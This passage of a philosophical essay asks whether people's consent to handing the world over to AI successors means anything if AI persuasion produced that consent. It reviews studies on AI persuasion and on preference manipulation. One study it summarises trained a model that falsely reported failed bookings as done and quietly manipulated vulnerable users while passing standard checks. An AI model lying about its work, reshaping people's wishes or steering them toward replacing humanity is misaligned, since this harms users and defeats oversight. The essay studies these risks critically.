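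Häyry offers the nurse protection from the drug, but he is not a natural ally of people who want humanity to continue. He thinks there is a strong, though not conclusive, case against having children, because they will suffer. He also gives little weight to the wish to have them, which he thinks comes largely from culture.

### Dissenters, majorities and children

Häyry thinks it would be wise for humanity to choose extinction, but permissible only if everyone agrees. Until then, he is willing to reason and plead with people, but not to compel them. He thinks people who don't want to go on living may end their own lives, but not the lives of those who do.

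On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that there is no neutral way to weigh one person's preferences against another's, or a person's preferences at one time against their preferences at another. He defends what he calls consent-based negative utilitarianism, in which a preference not to exist always takes priority over a preference to exist. If 99 of 100 possible people would be glad to be alive and one would wish never to have been born, the theory implies that it is better to create none of them. Tomasik is also drawn to a weaker version, in which enough people who are glad to exist can outweigh a few who aren't.

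In the planners' world these two vetoes conflict. At least one living person will surely object to the handover, and at least one of the 12.5 million children born each year would surely come to wish they hadn't been. Häyry's rule therefore blocks the handover, while the strict version of Tomasik's favours it. An appeal to consent doesn't settle the matter until we know whether the living or the unborn have to give it, though only the living can be asked.

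Unanimity among a billion people is unrealistic, so the planners would probably prefer a majority vote. If the 300 million people without the wish all voted for the handover, the planners would have to win over only just over 200 million others. The vote would then override the wish of nearly 500 million people.

Losing a vote is usually tolerable because the losers can try again. After a vote for a handover, they could do so only while they could still have children. People in favour don't need a vote for their own sake, since they can already choose not to have children. The vote would only give them the power to stop everyone else from having them. If even a million people went on having children, there would be no handover in the full sense, and everyone who simply wanted there to be human beings would still get their wish.

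Young children pose a further problem because they can't consent to belonging to the last generation, but would live with the result for longer than almost any voter. Parents make many serious decisions for their children, usually on the grounds that these are good for the child. It is much less clear that parents are entitled to decide that their child will never be a parent. Waiting until today's children grow up doesn't help if people keep having babies, because some people will always be too young to ask.

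The planners could avoid this problem if everyone voluntarily stopped having children for eighteen years and then voted. By then everyone would be an adult, and someone who was twenty at the start would be thirty-eight, possibly still able to have a child if the vote failed. This seems about the fairest procedure available, but it would require nearly as much agreement at the start as the vote was supposed to establish.

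Whether any such vote was valid would also depend on what had happened to the voters beforehand. A court can set aside a release because the person who signed it later comes to her senses and complains. If the planners had removed the wish thoroughly, nobody would complain, so the voters' satisfaction would be no evidence that their consent was valid. Someone would have to examine what the AI systems had said to the voters before the vote.

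## What AI persuasion can do, and what it means for consent to a handover

How suspicious an examiner should be of those conversations depends partly on how much AI systems can change people's minds. Researchers have run several large experiments on this since 2025, nearly all about political opinions.

### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest of these studies. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. On average, the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive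 combination of model, training and instructions would move it 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or moral appeals. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than a point. But what made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

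Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found large effects on voters too. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), they randomly assigned people to talk to a model arguing for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video adverts typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. However, Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the same would happen in a real campaign.

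AI systems are also more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups who talked to humans. The advantage over the best debaters disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later.

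In all these studies, researchers paid people to discuss a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for their own purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. On a yes-or-no question about basic income, this moved people by about 1 percentage point compared with those who had an unmodified chatbot, too little to distinguish from chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved a third group by 21 points. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to four in ten people in the first group. People in that group were also less inclined than others to keep using their chatbot.

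This suggests that covert persuasion would be hard for the planners. People asking for help with a recipe or a job application probably raise the future of humanity even less often than they raise basic income. The planners would have to ask people to discuss it, and people could decline.

A much smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), measured moral judgements, which are closer to people's values. It asked 53 people, mostly young adults, to rate the immorality of acts such as promoting an incompetent relative. One chatbot then tried to change some of each person's ratings, while a neutral chatbot discussed other cases. On a nine-point scale, the ratings that the first chatbot tried to raise rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and those it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Both changes were still present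 two weeks later, and ratings of the cases discussed by the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The neutral cases are an imperfect check for this drift because they started near the middle, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out as an explanation.

### What a changed answer leaves open

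None of these experiments asked about the end of humanity, and searches found no similar experiment on attitudes to human extinction or replacement by AI. The nearest study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed an audience at Harvard about how likely AI is to cause extinction or something similarly severe. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. But these answers are predictions, and someone who thinks extinction is as likely as not may want humanity to continue as much as anyone else does.

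Even a large shift in the average needn't mean that anybody has lost the wish. Suppose 80 people each rate their wish for humanity to continue at 80 out of 100, and the average later falls to 70. Every rating may have fallen by 10 points, and then everyone still has the wish. Or the planners may have removed the wish from ten people, whose ratings fell from 80 to 0, while the other seventy stayed at 80.

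Opinions about policy may also be easier to change than the wish that humanity continue. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish passing wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A view about basic income is often about means, so someone can change it and still want nobody to be poor. The choir director's wish that people keep singing plainsong looks more like a commitment or a value.

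Kanwal and Tran also point out that asking people what they prefer partly forms the preference. People like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. Similarly, a person might accept "a worthy successor to humanity" but refuse a plan under which nobody has children again, even if both descriptions refer to the same plan.

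A survey can't distinguish a nurse who has lost her wish from one who keeps quiet about it or has suppressed it while the AI system's arguments are fresh in her mind. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of how manipulative conversations changed the beliefs of 1,035 people, leaves open whether such changes last or are just passing compliance. The fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 suggests that much of the change was temporary. But the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also give some evidence against mere compliance, because people who only wanted to please the researchers would be unlikely to keep doing so months later.

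The experiments also fall far short of what the planners could try. Conversations of ten or fifteen minutes reveal little about the effects of years of conversation, or about AI systems much better than today's. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect of stealth persuasion grew over eight weeks, but each person had only two or three brief conversations, so the effect had little chance to grow. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether AI systems can remove the wish that humanity continue.

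### A belief that brings relief

People might also lose the wish without anyone setting out to remove it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests that beliefs welcoming replacement by AI may spread because they relieve distress. People who build AI want to think well of themselves, yet most of them know the arguments that it could end in disaster. Others are sad that machines may soon outdo them at everything they are proud of, or afraid of ending up on the losing side of history. The idea that AI is humanity's rightful heir eases all these tensions, and it lets builders see themselves as heroes and the disaster as a good future. Kulveit argues that such an idea can spread whether or not it is true.

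He adds that AI systems may spread it too. Chatbot personalities that convince people they are conscious can win attention and protection, which helps them spread. But companies want their assistants to seem harmless and often instruct them to deny being conscious. Kulveit thinks the result is a softer message about partnership and cosmic evolution, and he finds its overall effect unclear.

Kulveit supports this hypothesis with quotations rather than measurements. Researchers could test it by having some people read an alarming article about AI and others a dull one, then presenting both groups with the idea of a worthy successor. If he is right, the alarmed group should find the idea more attractive. A survey showing that the idea is more popular among AI developers would be weaker evidence, since developers differ from other people in many ways besides their distress.

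Advocates of a handover can reply that an idea's appeal doesn't make it false. It is a relief to believe that one's illness is curable, and sometimes that belief is true. One could also explain fear of AI in a similar way, since people who fear it may enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret. Kulveit thinks successionism is false, but he argues for that separately from his explanation of why the idea might spread. If his hypothesis is correct, the fact that many people have come to accept a handover is weaker evidence that they found good reasons for it.

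### How training can reward a changed wish

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the kinds of answer people like more common. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), this rewards agreeing with users even when they are wrong about the facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that users rate flattering answers more highly and are more willing to use them again. Findings are mixed on how much of the flattery comes from this training, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026).

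Flattery alone would tend to protect the nurse's wish, because a flattering chatbot would tell her she is right to want humanity to continue. A wish like hers is at risk when a system can't give people what they want but can get a better rating by changing what they want.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, now well out of date, on the approval of simulated users. In one task the model had to book tickets, but its booking tool failed, and users gave it poor ratings if it admitted this. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to put users off the trip with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The second tactic resembles the planners' scheme on a small scale, because training rewarded the model for weakening a wish it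 couldn't fulfil.

In another task, only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the problem. Because the study used no real users, it shows what this kind of training can produce but not how commercial chatbots behave.

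Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain the incentive with a simple model. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would become a conspiracy theorist if a system showed them to him. He would rate the first one −100 by his present standards and, once he had changed, each later one 100. If the system maximizes the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him the theories breaks even after two steps and is 100 points ahead after three. Over any longer period, its best strategy is therefore to convert him, even if nothing in its objective favours conspiracy theories.

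They compare eight goals one could give such a system. The goals differ mainly in which of a person's changing preferences count. The table applies six of them to the nurse, assuming that the handover is coming and that the system can either talk her out of her wish or leave her alone.

| What the system tries to satisfy | What this means for the nurse's wish |
|---|---|
| Her wishes at each moment | Removal pays, because it spares her decades of frustration |
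| Her wishes at the end | Removal pays, and her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Her wishes at the start | Removal doesn't pay if she objects to it at the start, but the system may also resist a change of mind she has good reasons for |
| The wishes she would have had without the system | Removal doesn't pay if she would have kept the wish, but neither does helping her to think more clearly |
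| Her wishes at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | The system may not remove the wish or influence her wishes in any other way |
| Only what every possible version of her likes at least as much as being left alone | The system may not remove the wish if any version of her objects, and may be able to do very little |

The other two goals are to look only one step ahead and to treat one set of preferences as the correct one. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight goals either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use. They suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the second row, because people judge an answer after it has affected them.

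Later work applies the same worry to whole societies. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually builds its own aims into users' wishes while appearing to serve them. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained models to win over simulated audiences, raises the possibility that such models will shape the preferences by which people judge them. If that happened before a vote on a handover, voters would judge the successors by standards the successors had helped to set.

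### What agreement is worth when the beneficiary produced it

If the nurse and her neighbours vote for a handover, their vote would normally be some evidence that the handover is acceptable, because people usually object to plans that are bad for them. The more likely they would have been to approve a bad plan, the weaker that evidence is.

Suppose an observer initially thinks that a handover plan is as likely to be acceptable as not. Left to themselves, people would approve an acceptable plan 80% of the time and an unacceptable one 20% of the time. A vote in favour should then raise the observer's confidence that the plan is acceptable from 50% to 80%. Now suppose that the successors or their makers have very persuasive AI systems, which win the vote 95% of the time if the plan is acceptable and 90% of the time if it isn't. A vote in favour should then raise the observer's confidence only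 to about 51%. A vote against should still lower it to about 33%, because people would have refused in spite of the persuasion.

A large majority in favour of a handover is little extra evidence that they are right if the same AI system persuaded them all. When 500 million people think a question through separately, their mistakes may partly cancel out, but people persuaded by the same system probably share its mistakes.

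The experiments give some reason to expect AI systems to persuade people of bad ideas as well as good ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) randomly assigned people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to a model that argued for or against it, and found that the models could persuade people to believe such theories. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect lying. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit warns against confusing "progress on persuasion and progress on moral philosophy".

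Advice can be useful even when the adviser has an interest in the outcome. A surgeon who earns money from an operation may be right to recommend it, and the patient can weigh the risks against what she wants from life or ask another surgeon. But if the surgeon first makes her stop caring whether she can walk, her consent is very weak evidence that the operation is good for her, because he has changed the standard she would have judged it by. If the planners' AI systems have talked to everyone, there may also be nobody left to give an independent second opinion.

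Some precautions would make a vote better evidence. People with no stake in the result could run the discussions, with equally capable AI systems arguing for and against. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) supports warning people beforehand, and some participants in one of its studies were also told about the motives of the model they would talk to. Auditors could also have the planners' own system argue against the handover to a random sample of voters. If it changed as many minds against the handover as it had changed in favor, the vote would mostly reflect the system's skill.

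If the AI that would benefit from a handover brought about people's agreement to it, their vote leaves an observer roughly as uncertain as before about whether the handover is a good idea. Their agreement isn't evidence against the handover, since people can be manipulated into believing something true. But that much uncertainty is a poor basis for doing something irreversible.

### Whether antifrustrationists can use this objection

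Antifrustrationists who count only present wishes give the nurse the same score however she lost her wish that humanity continue, so they have no reason to care, for its own sake, how the planners won the vote. They also don't need her vote as evidence that the handover is a good idea.

But they do need to know whether the wish is gone, and they usually have only people's word for it. Suppose all 700 million people say they no longer mind, but one in ten has suppressed the wish or will recover it within a few years. If each of those 70 million people has a wish of strength 10, the handover would cause 700 million units of frustration. Under Fehige's Pareto principle, even one such person prevents the handover from counting as better than continuing. A system trained to get people to say yes may be very good at that without removing any wishes.

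Antifrustrationists can therefore doubt that the vote shows whether people still wish for humanity to continue. If a brain scan could reliably show that the wish was gone, they would have to drop this objection. Other critics could still object that the party that benefits from the handover had produced the agreement.

On the whole-life view, the nurse's old wish still counts, no matter who talked her out of it, unless antifrustrationists accept Parfit's exception for wishes that people have rejected as mistaken. They would then have to find out whether she really rejected the judgement behind her wish. She may sincerely say that she did, but if the system was persuasive enough, she would probably say so whether or not she had.

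Carroll and colleagues found a similar limit in their model. They found that keeping all the numbers in Bob's example and changing only the story can make the influence on him seem desirable. The numbers show how each version of Bob rates each outcome, but not which version's ratings should count. Fehige's scores don't show this either, so an antifrustrationist who wants to treat some changes of mind as illegitimate needs grounds other than the scores.

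The planners' own agreement with antifrustrationism may need the same scrutiny. If they came to accept it through long conversations with the AI systems that would take control, or because it eased their distress about what they were building, their confidence is no better evidence than the voters'. The argument could still be sound, but people who had not had those conversations would need to check it.
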